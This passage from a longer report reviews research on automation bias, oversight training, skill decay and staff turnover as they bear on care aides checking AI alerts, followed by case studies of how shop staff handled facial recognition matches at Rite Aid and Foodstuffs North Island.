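Not every comparison favours experienced workers. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, found no significant difference in errors by experience with mammography or with AI tools. A pilot study can easily miss a real difference, but the result is a reason not to assume that the pattern in the table always holds.

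### Estimating tumour cells

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured task experience in a pathology experiment, but nearly all the participants had plenty of experience. In the experiment, 28 pathology staff, mostly qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI model. About half of the model's estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors.

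The AI reduced the average error. But in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7 percent), someone moved from the correct side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29 cases, the AI corrected a mistake. Nobody repeated the task without AI after the two weeks, so a few of the 38 changes may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it). This reliance fell by 0.06 (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.09) for each step up through four experience bands, which ran from under five years to over fifteen. The model therefore predicts a difference of about 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, a moderate effect when average reliance was around 0.5. But only two of the 28 participants had under five years' experience, so the result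 mostly compares experienced people with very experienced ones. It also can't separate the effect of learning on the job from differences in who stays in it for fifteen years.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a preprint of a paper published in 2024, tested whether general knowledge of AI protects people from deferring to it too much. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten planes, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually got advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

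In answers Horowitz and Kahn collected in 2022, reliance on the AI rose with knowledge of AI and then fell. People with the least AI background changed their answer about 20 percent of the time, those in the middle 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. The curve was statistically significant, but the differences were small and included changes for the better. Most people had not yet used a chatbot in 2022, so an average person today might sit at a different point on the curve. Still, a new aide with a little AI experience isn't necessarily safer than one with none.

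People who were better at the task also deferred less to AI. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the civilians 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent because it counts those as shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

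Kahn and colleagues' figures can't show whether cadets were better or worse than civilians at taking correct advice they needed. The study classed 44.4 percent of the cadets' easy rounds with AI advice as rejections of correct advice, and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. But the totals behind these percentages roughly match the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had no reason to change it.

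It is also unclear why the cadets were harder to mislead. They knew more about AI, had military training and answered three years later than the civilians. They were also much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, which is barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking the AI's answer, so some of the measured automation bias was arguably sensible. But when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for AI background and practice scores, the gap between the groups remained, and neither factor predicted who followed wrong advice. Neither group did this work for a living, so employers can learn more from the comparison about education and selection than about time in a job.

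### Having seen the system fail

Older research has examined experience with the system itself, which every newcomer to a product lacks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21 and 75 percent of participants acted on it, depending on the experiment. Most of them had not checked all the readings that would have exposed the mistake. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were the least likely to check properly.

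In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more than a run of correct advice did. They also concluded that some people look at contradicting information without taking it in, so getting someone to open the right screen is not always enough.

A new aide would learn about some failures much sooner than others. In the home with ten false fall alarms a day, the aide will encounter a false alarm within a shift or two, but missed falls are far rarer. Suppose residents fall twice a week and the sensors miss one fall in ten, so the home has a missed fall about every five weeks. An aide who works 40 of the week's 168 hours would be on duty for one about every 21 weeks. With 100 percent turnover and everyone equally likely to leave, about three in ten new aides would quit before being on duty for a missed fall.

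Even long-serving workers may never have seen the AI fail. An aide could work beside a reliable sensor for two years without ever finding someone on the floor whom it had missed, and become steadily less inclined to look. That would fit Mosier's research, in which more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, and the crash in Tempe, where the operator had driven the route 73 times.

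### When correcting the AI takes work

People may also accept a wrong output because rejecting it takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra work. The report describes this finding accurately, but the original paper has another result that changes the lesson for employers.

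Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output but had chosen them themselves. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

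Having to type the right figure made participants reject fewer of the AI's figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66 percent for other participants (p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. Whether the greater acceptance matters depends on how harmful it is to miss a wrong figure compared with rejecting a correct one.

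Some of the other results bear on new workers:

- Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the task's rules.
- Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Only some participants had answered the questions about their attitudes, and scepticism may go with other traits.
- A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.
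- Three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people noticeably more careful later, unlike the failures in Manzey's research.

The gap between 82 and 31 percent suggests that some workers who appear to defer to the AI don't know enough to object. Telling a new aide to be more sceptical of heart-rate messages would not give them that knowledge.

The wish to avoid effort can also make an aide less likely to defer to the AI. In the experiment, accepting the AI's output was the easy choice. But accepting a fall alert means walking to the room, while dismissing it takes one tap, so laziness or exhaustion would produce false overrides. When the handset is silent, the easy choice is to trust it and stay put, which leads to omission errors. To predict a tired newcomer's mistakes, a manager could start by asking which response takes less work.

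### Hurry, blame and status

Of these other causes, time pressure has the clearest evidence. Rosbach and colleagues gave pathologists a ten-second countdown on half of the images, and reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Pathologists abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice 19 times in each condition, but with the countdown their resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, this increase is only suggestive. In the nine-country survey, people also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and more obscured pictures.

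A countdown poorly represents the time pressure on a night aide, who may have time to think about an alert but not to go and check it. Rosbach and colleagues cite other research in which time pressure reduced reliance, so the effect probably depends on which option is quicker.

Fear of blame can make people follow an AI they don't believe. Two of the nine radiologists in the brain-scan experiment told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it. A new aide on probation might reason the same way about a medication alert. However, holding people accountable does not reliably make them check more. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing airline-style accountability on pilots of highly automated aircraft had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but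 they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Low status could also lead to deference, since a junior worker who overrules the system is also overruling whoever bought it. The closest experiment here studied people's concern about how they look to others, and it found the opposite effect. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that participants with such concerns followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, even though they knew that the AI was 85 percent accurate. Their own answers were right only about a quarter of the time. A new aide might therefore ignore good alerts to seem competent, but might also obey bad ones to stay out of trouble. Which of these happens may depend on what the home's managers praise and punish.

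Limited English would probably matter mainly by making mistaken alerts harder to recognize and reject. An aide who has to puzzle out an explanation in English will take longer to reject an alert, and Beck's experiment suggests that fewer people will bother if rejection takes more effort. The aide may also miss the word that reveals the mistake. This is an inference from an experiment on US residents reading tables, and it would not apply to an alert that anyone can check by walking into a room.

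### How much carries over to care aides

Care aides might defer to AI more or less than the participants in these experiments did. Even the inexperienced radiologists, who had been reading scans for only a few months, were doctors with years of medical training, so an aide with two weeks' training might defer more than they did. Aides might defer less than the online volunteers, who had little reason to care about the answer, because an aide has to face the resident the next morning.

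*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI experiments, suggests that deference may depend heavily on who is using the AI. Nine of the studies it reviewed found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their field. Three other studies also did this, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. The review attributes the difference largely to a lack of incentive to check, but the experts also knew more, so these studies can't separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. That distinction matters for new aides, who presumably care about residents as much as anyone but know less about them.

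The tasks are also a poor match for care work. Most took minutes or a few hours and put the evidence on the same screen as the advice, while an aide may have to leave one person to check on another. Apart from Skitka's simulator, they mainly tested how people responded to wrong advice, not whether they noticed problems when the system gave no warning. There is little research comparing novices with experienced staff when a fall triggers no alert, the problem that worries care homes most.

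### What a test on care aides would need

New workers can reasonably be expected to follow more wrong outputs than experienced workers do when checking those outputs takes expert judgement. The radiology results support this fairly well, and the pathology results are consistent with it. There is little reason to expect a large gap for outputs that an aide can check by looking, provided the aide does look. People new to a particular system may plausibly check it less, but the evidence for this comes from simulations. None of these findings provides a number that a care home could use in a staffing plan.

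A direct test would compare three groups of aides: those new to care, those with care experience who are new to the home, and those who have worked in the home for at least a year. Comparing the two groups of newcomers would show how task experience affects deference to AI. Comparing the experienced newcomers with the long-serving aides would show the effect of knowing the system and the residents. A short questionnaire could measure the aides' experience with AI.

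Each aide would need to handle cases the AI gets right, cases it gets wrong and problems it misses, some with the AI and some without. Without the unaided cases, a poor score could reflect weak care skills instead of deference. Researchers would have to record how often aides reject correct outputs as well as how often they correct errors, since a group that rejects everything would catch every wrong output. For low-risk tasks such as visit notes, researchers could put known errors into the normal workflow. Tests of missed falls would need an actor or a training room, because researchers can't leave a resident on the floor to test a sensor.

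The test would need about 105 aides, more than twice the staff of the 50-aide home. If each response were independent, researchers would need about 97 errors per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a group that corrects 40 percent of errors from one that corrects 60 percent. But responses from the same aide will tend to be alike. If each aide is given five errors and the correlation between their responses is a modest 0.2, each of the three groups needs about 35 aides.

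Researchers should also retest the same aides over several months, because comparing new and long-serving aides at one point in time can't show whether people improved or the weaker ones left. At 100 percent annual turnover, about 39 percent of a group would leave within six months, so a group would have to start with about 58 aides to finish with 35. The researchers would also need to follow the leavers to their next jobs to find out whether they were the ones who missed the errors.

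## How long oversight training lasts

Employers usually try to make up for workers' inexperience by training them, and the EU's AI Act calls for this. Training helps a night aide catch an AI system's error only if the aide has attended a session before the error occurs, the session improved the aide's ability to catch errors, and the improvement has lasted. There is good evidence on how fast people lose practical skills, but much less on whether training makes people better at catching AI errors.

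### Doctors with twenty hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what large language models (the AI behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. A random half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

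The physicians with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average understates the effect because only three of the six cases had errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the gap among those who did was probably even larger.

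Twenty hours is more than a quarter of the 75 hours that US federal rules require for a nursing assistant's whole training, so few care homes would spend that long on AI. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show that the course was useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. Correct advice on the same three cases also helped the first group, which accounts for part of the gap. The safe conclusion is that doctors can still be misled after 20 hours of training.

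*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) also had no untrained group. Its 185 second-year medical students heard an introductory lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained the most. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not reliably whether it had helped. An aide with the same difficulty would not know which alerts to take to the nurse.

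### Short courses for people outside the professions

No trial appears to have tested AI training on care aides. The nearest evidence on nonprofessionals comes from schools, and the results conflict.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. One was a brief introduction to ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, and took about three and a half minutes longer to read. The students then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

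| | Short introduction | Longer text on limits and use |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in the first row was not statistically significant, but the rise in the second was (p = 0.025). Across both rows, students with the longer text made the right choice about ChatGPT's advice 57 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the others. The longer text seems mainly to have made students more suspicious. It also made them feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

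With 36 students, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text reduced reliance on wrong advice. One text warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which is more specific than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. Puppart and Aru also excluded five people who had spent under 30 seconds on the text, but a care home can't exclude staff who skim the handout.

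A longer, more practical course had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. Workshop pupils discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, check the answer and try again if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

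Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7 percent for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But their final marks were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

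The school's timetable, not random assignment, decided which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test, and if they were the less diligent ones, their absence would make the result look better than it should. Still, the contrast with the Estonian text makes sense, because the French pupils had practised checking answers while the Estonian students had only read about it.

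The French pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and knowledge of it had essentially no correlation with their marks (r = 0.01). A home that ends its training with a form asking staff whether they feel confident using the system would learn very little about who can catch an error.

Both experiments used text from a chatbot, so they are more relevant to checking AI-written visit notes than to answering fall alerts. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training and habituation can make AI safer to use for decisions under time pressure, but their comparison of cadets with civilians did not test training.

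None of these experiments shows whether the benefit of AI training lasts for months. The best available guide to that is research on other skills.

### How fast unused skills fade

Researchers usually study skill decay by training people, leaving them without practice for a while and testing them again. In the best-known review of such studies, Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports the review's main findings that people tested within a day had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations), while those tested after more than a year had lost 1.40 standard deviations. After a loss of that size, someone who was average at the end of training would rank at about the 8th percentile of the newly trained group.

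That last figure is weakly supported because only 2 percent of the results, about four, came from gaps of more than a year. Half came from gaps of a week or less. A 2013 review by Wang and colleagues, which covered only tasks relevant to workplaces, found a smaller loss of 0.71 after three to six months.

In the 1998 review, average losses were larger for mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than for physical ones (0.75), and larger for accuracy (1.02) than for speed (0.33). This is discouraging for AI oversight, which mostly calls for accurate judgement. However, the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which people probably forget faster than meaningful material.

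A much larger review, Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. It estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months as measured by accuracy, 13 months by speed, and 11 months by a combination of the two. The review includes only skills that involve physical movement, so it applies fairly well to counting a pulse by hand, but not to deciding whether a message about a resident's heart rate is believable. No similar estimate seems to exist for judging AI output.

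Tatel's earlier dissertation, which used almost the same data, found that skills declined at a roughly steady rate. Accuracy held up better when people had occasional chances to practise, and people generally kept real-world skills better than artificial laboratory ones. Early studies also found that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but that helps little when the first attempt matters, as it does with a resident on the floor. Many studies averaged several attempts, so Tatel thinks they understate how badly people do on the first.

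How well people learned a skill in the first place should matter too, but there is little evidence on this. A 1992 review by Driskell and colleagues found that overlearning, or practising beyond the point of competence, improved retention by a moderate 0.63 standard deviations. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this effect, though 87 percent of the studies they reviewed did not report enough to tell. Tatel points out that most people never practise enough in training for a skill to become automatic, and an aide with two weeks to learn the whole job won't either.

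Only skills that people don't use decay in this way. In the home with ten false fall alarms a day, aides often practise answering alerts but rarely practise dealing with a fall that the sensor has missed. In the earlier example, that happened on a given aide's shifts about once every 21 weeks. If this skill faded as fast as accuracy does in physical skills, an aide would lose more than a third of the benefit of training by the first missed fall.

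### Five minutes of practice a month

Resuscitation is a good comparison because care staff train for it, seldom do it and have to get it right immediately. CPR skills often decline within three months of a course, among both professionals and the public, according to the American Heart Association's guidelines on resuscitation training, *Part 12* (2025).

Police officers are closer to care aides, since they are frontline workers without medical careers. *Comparison of Long-Term Effects between Chest Compression-Only CPR Training and Conventional CPR* found that all the officers it followed performed CPR well right after training and worse three months later. Those who had learned only chest compressions kept their skills better than those who had also learned rescue breaths. A new aide might similarly remember one rule, such as "always go and look", for longer than a talk on how AI works.

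Skills sometimes decline more slowly. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a survey of 205 medical students in which average retention was 90 percent after one month and 74 percent after 18 months. Medical students may see or practise resuscitation during that time, which most police officers and aides do not.

Short refreshers help. A 2011 trial by Sutton and colleagues, described in *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, gave 89 hospital staff who cared for children training sessions of about five minutes at the start and after one, three and six months. Staff were 2.3 times as likely to retain their skills after two sessions and 2.9 times as likely after three. Those who trained only with automated feedback from a defibrillator did worse than those who had only an instructor,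 which is a reason for caution about leaving training in AI oversight to an app.

In another trial, more frequent practice led to better CPR among nurses after a year, and the group that practised monthly had the largest share of excellent performers. But attendance fell as sessions became more frequent. If the less committed nurses dropped out, the monthly schedule would look more effective than it was.

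Spreading out the initial course can also help. One trial randomly assigned emergency medical staff to learn infant resuscitation either in four weekly sessions or on two consecutive days. Three months later, the weekly group was better at ventilating an infant with a mask and at inserting a needle into bone, though no better at chest compressions. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* (Lee, 2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that spaced training generally led to better retention than a single session, though several of the studies had a notable risk of bias.

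This favours five-minute oversight training sessions at shift handovers over one long morning a year. CPR is easier to assess, though, because a manikin can measure exactly how deep a compression went. Practice at checking AI would need cases with known answers, which someone at the home or the vendor would have to prepare.

### Losing a skill by working with AI

Deskilling is when people get worse at a task because a machine has been doing part of it for them. It can overlap with ordinary skill decay, but it can also happen to people who do the job every day, so time since the last training course is a poor measure of it.

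The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that, in examinations without AI, doctors detected growths less often after they had begun using AI than before. Medical Economics cites endoscopists, the doctors who do these examinations, as a documented case of deskilling.

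The study was observational, so other changes over the same period, such as different patients or busier doctors, could have lowered detection. If AI was the cause, lack of practice doesn't explain the drop well, because these doctors were still looking at bowels through a camera. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out, and searched less actively when it was off.

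An aide could develop the same habit with fall sensors. An aide who has stopped looking in on quiet rooms may still not check them on a night when the sensors are down, even though checking takes almost no skill. A refresher course on how the sensors work would do little to change this, but an occasional shift without them might help.

Turnover limits deskilling in one respect, since someone who leaves after four months has had little time to grow dependent on a system. But an aide who started in a home full of sensors may never have learned to manage without them. A before-and-after study like the one on colonoscopy would not detect this problem, because the aide had no earlier skill to lose.

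### Training a staff that keeps changing

Even perfect training is no help to staff who haven't had it yet. Suppose a home trains everyone on its payroll at regular sessions, fills each vacancy immediately with someone untrained, and gives newcomers nothing until the next session. By the equal-chances formula, with annual turnover r, a share e^(−rt) of the staff who attended a session is still there t years later, and everyone else is untrained. Averaged over a gap of T years between sessions, the untrained share is

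1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

The table applies this to three of the earlier turnover rates. The last column shows the position at 100 percent turnover on the day before a session, when it is worst.

| Sessions | England, 23.6% turnover | US home care, 75.5% | 100% turnover | 100% turnover, day before a session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 11% | 30% | 37% | 63% |
| Quarterly | 3% | 9% | 12% | 22% |
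| Monthly | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

In the 50-aide home with 100 percent turnover, annual sessions leave an average of 18 aides untrained, rising to about 32 just before the next session. Monthly sessions leave an average of two untrained. A stable core of staff helps most when sessions are rare. With the core of 30 long-serving aides, annual sessions leave an average of 25 percent of staff untrained instead of 37 percent, but monthly sessions leave 4 percent untrained with or without the core.

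These figures assume full attendance. If a random half of the staff attend each monthly session, about 11 percent are untrained on average, roughly the same as with quarterly sessions and full attendance. Absences in a real home would not be random, because night staff, who are the ones alone with the handset, would miss most daytime sessions.

Annual training looks even worse when forgetting is taken into account. CPR skills often show decay after about three months. If oversight training also lasts three months, then with annual sessions and 100 percent turnover, an average of 37 percent of staff have had no training, 41 percent were trained more than three months ago, and only 22 percent were trained within the past three months. Quarterly sessions raise that last share to 88 percent.

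A home can avoid the untrained column entirely by training each aide before the first shift and using later sessions as refreshers. With 50 departures a year, that means about one induction a week, so each one has to be short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first interactions with a system strongly shape how they behave with it later, which is another reason to train early. An aide who works with the sensors for two months before the first lesson will already have habits in using them.

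### When an update makes everyone a beginner

Training can also go out of date when the AI system changes, even if no staff leave. Gaube and colleagues list changes in a model's performance over time among the main challenges for oversight, along with the faster pace at which developers now deploy systems. After a major update, fall sensors might raise fewer false alarms when duvets slip but miss more residents who slide slowly off a mattress. An aide who had worked in the building for two years would still know the residents, but much of what they had learned about when to trust the sensors would be wrong, whereas a newcomer would have nothing to unlearn.

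Suppose that one update a year, at a random time, makes all earlier training on the system useless, leaving all staff untrained until the next session. At 100 percent turnover, the average untrained share rises from 37 to 63 percent with annual sessions, from 12 to 22 percent with quarterly ones and from 4 to 8 percent with monthly ones. Most updates will change less, so this is a worst case. The vendor could prevent much of the problem by announcing what will change, so that the home can hold a session on the day of the update.

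### The aide who leaves after four months

An aide who stays for four months could miss an error because they never learned how to catch it, or because they learned and then lost the skill. When they leave, the home also loses any skill they still had.

If the home trains once a year, an aide who stays four months has a one in three chance of being there for a session, and such aides spend an average of 83 percent of their time in the job untrained. The figure is 38 percent with quarterly sessions and 12 percent with monthly ones. If the home instead trained aides on their first day and they never practised, they would miss about 15 percent of the benefit on average over the four months, assuming the skill faded as fast as accuracy in a physical skill. Forgetting is therefore a larger problem than waiting for training only when sessions are about monthly or when training comes before the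 first shift. Skills that depend on judgement may fade faster, but they would have to fade several times faster for forgetting to matter more than the wait for annual training.

So for workers who leave within months, the main problem is that they never learned the skills, and better scheduling fixes only part of that. The Estonian students had all read their text minutes before the test, yet those given the fuller version handled ChatGPT's advice no better than the rest. A home could record all its aides as trained and still have few who can recognise a wrong output.

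When a trained worker leaves, the care home loses their skill, though the care sector does not always lose it. The home must then start again with an untrained replacement.

The 30 long-serving aides, by contrast, have attended every session, so they are more at risk from training decay, deskilling and system updates. Repeating an introductory talk on AI every year would do little for them. They would probably gain more from a few minutes' practice on the rare cases and a warning when the system changes.

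## What happened when shop staff checked facial recognition alerts

The public record shows how frontline workers check AI outputs in shops, but so far not in care homes. Several chains use facial recognition to spot people they have banned or suspect of theft. When the software reports a match, a shop worker has to decide quickly whether it is right. If the worker gets it wrong, the person harmed is in the shop and can complain, go to a newspaper or bring a legal case. Regulators have examined one chain in the United States and one in New Zealand closely enough to show fairly well how staff handled the alerts.

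These records contain many more commission errors than omission errors. Shoppers know when staff throw them out by mistake, but usually nobody notices when a banned person walks past the cameras without triggering an alert.

### From the camera to the customer

The process starts with a watchlist, a database of pictures of people the shop wants to keep out or monitor. Cameras photograph everyone who comes in, and the software scores how closely each face resembles the faces on the watchlist. If a score passes a threshold the company has chosen, the software alerts staff. A worker compares the two pictures, finds the person in the shop and acts, for instance by asking them to leave.

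Staff therefore have to match faces twice. They first compare two photographs, then compare a photograph with the customers in the shop. By then the person may be in another aisle or standing next to someone who looks similar.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, filed a complaint against the company. Rite Aid settled, so no court has tested the FTC's allegations.

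Rite Aid asked its staff to check the alerts. Each alert generally showed the watchlist picture and the new picture, with an instruction to follow if the worker believed they showed the same person. For most people on the watchlist, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the software's score for the match, so a worker could not tell a strong match from one that had barely passed the threshold.

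Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company had no record that the employee had received it. The materials often covered little more than how to use the app and add people to the watchlist. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid never taught any employee how to compare two faces, or how to judge whether a picture was good enough to compare. Some employees used the system without authorisation, and so without training.

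Staff could have spotted some of the mistakes without any training. In one case the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Staff called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the match was wrong. The difference was so obvious that they probably acted on the alert without comparing the two pictures properly. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

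Staff also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was only to observe someone or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing them.

Even when employees caught an error, little changed. A later version of the system let them mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to record an outcome for every alert. Rite Aid did not enforce the policy, and between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts. In May 2020, employees at a store in the Bronx added one picture to the watchlist. By July it had triggered more than 1,000 alerts, nearly 5 percent of the chain's total over that period. More than 99 percent of them came from stores in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for under 3 percent of these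 alerts, and in every case it was a bad match.

A worker in Los Angeles who rejected one of these alerts had no way of knowing that colleagues in other stores were rejecting the same picture. Somebody at head office could have noticed this within days and deleted the picture. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of work to systemic oversight. Another picture triggered over 900 alerts across more than 130 stores in five days, and in several cases staff acted on the match, such as by asking shoppers to leave.

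The proposed settlement, which the FTC announced with the complaint, barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. If the company later used a similar biometric system, it would have to tell people when it added them to the database or took action against them because of an alert. Rite Aid was bankrupt at the time, so the order needed approval from both the bankruptcy court and the federal district court.

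In its facial recognition allegations, the FTC objects to blurred pictures, a lack of testing, and weak training and supervision, but it does not mention turnover. A worker with ten years in the store would have had the same blurred pictures and no more training in comparing them.

### Two checkers in New Zealand

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative, trialled facial recognition in 25 New Zealand stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. It designed the safeguards with feedback from the privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Two trained staff members had to verify each match, much as the EU's AI Act requires for remote biometric identification. The watchlists covered only people who had done something seriously harmful, particularly violent offenders, and staff could not add children or people they thought were vulnerable. Stores did not share their watchlists,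 so a picture from one store could not trigger alerts across the country as the Bronx picture did.

Cameras scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat scans of the same person. The software raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed as matches and 534 (31 percent) were not. Even if all 534 were false, the software raised only about one false alert for every 420,000 scans. Nearly a third of the alerts could still be wrong because so few of the people walking in were on a watchlist, the same problem as with the 99.5 percent accurate fall camera.

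About half of the alerts led staff to approach someone, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). That comes to about 871 approaches, so staff must have left alone more than 300 people with confirmed matches. They evidently did not treat a confirmed match as an order to act.

### Five mistakes or 117

Published error counts for this trial range from five to 117, largely because they measure different things. Foodstuffs first reported one misidentification, plus four cases in which staff established the customer's identity after speaking to them. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* argued that all five were mistaken identity. The final report by Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, counted nine misidentified customers, two of whom staff had asked to leave.

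The highest count comes from a critic, Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, who took it from the Privacy Commissioner's full inquiry report. It has four parts:

- up to 13 cases in which staff approached someone without the required check by two people, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person
- 31 cases in which staff approached someone but did not record whether the match was right
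- 70 cases in which the notes were unclear about both the match and whether staff approached anyone
- 3 further cases with similarly unclear notes.

The smaller counts appear to be subsets of the larger ones. The 13 cases presumably include Scarlatti's nine. In the other four, staff would then have skipped the check without, as far as anyone knows, approaching the wrong person. The remaining 104 are gaps in the records. Some may involve an unrecorded mistake, but there is no evidence that most do.

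The error rate also depends on the denominator. Sagen compares the 117 with the total number of alerts, which she gives as 1,736. Consumer NZ prefers the number of approaches, because staff can confront the wrong shopper only when they approach someone. The table uses approaches.

| Cases counted as errors | Number | Share of about 871 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person approached, according to Scarlatti | 9 | 1.0% |
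| All suspected failures of the checking process | 13 | 1.5% |
| Those 13, plus approaches with no match recorded | 44 | 5.1% |
| Those 44, plus cases with unclear notes | 117 | 13.4% |

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that staff approached the wrong person in every unclear case. The true rate is probably closer to the figures at the top of the table, since people tend to object when wrongly accused. But shoppers whom staff only spoke to might never have learned why, so they might not have objected.

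Foodstuffs North Island claimed to have "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That figure cannot describe the software alone, because only 69 percent of its alerts were confirmed matches. It is closer to the combined accuracy of the software and the staff, and it suggests that the staff caught many false alerts.

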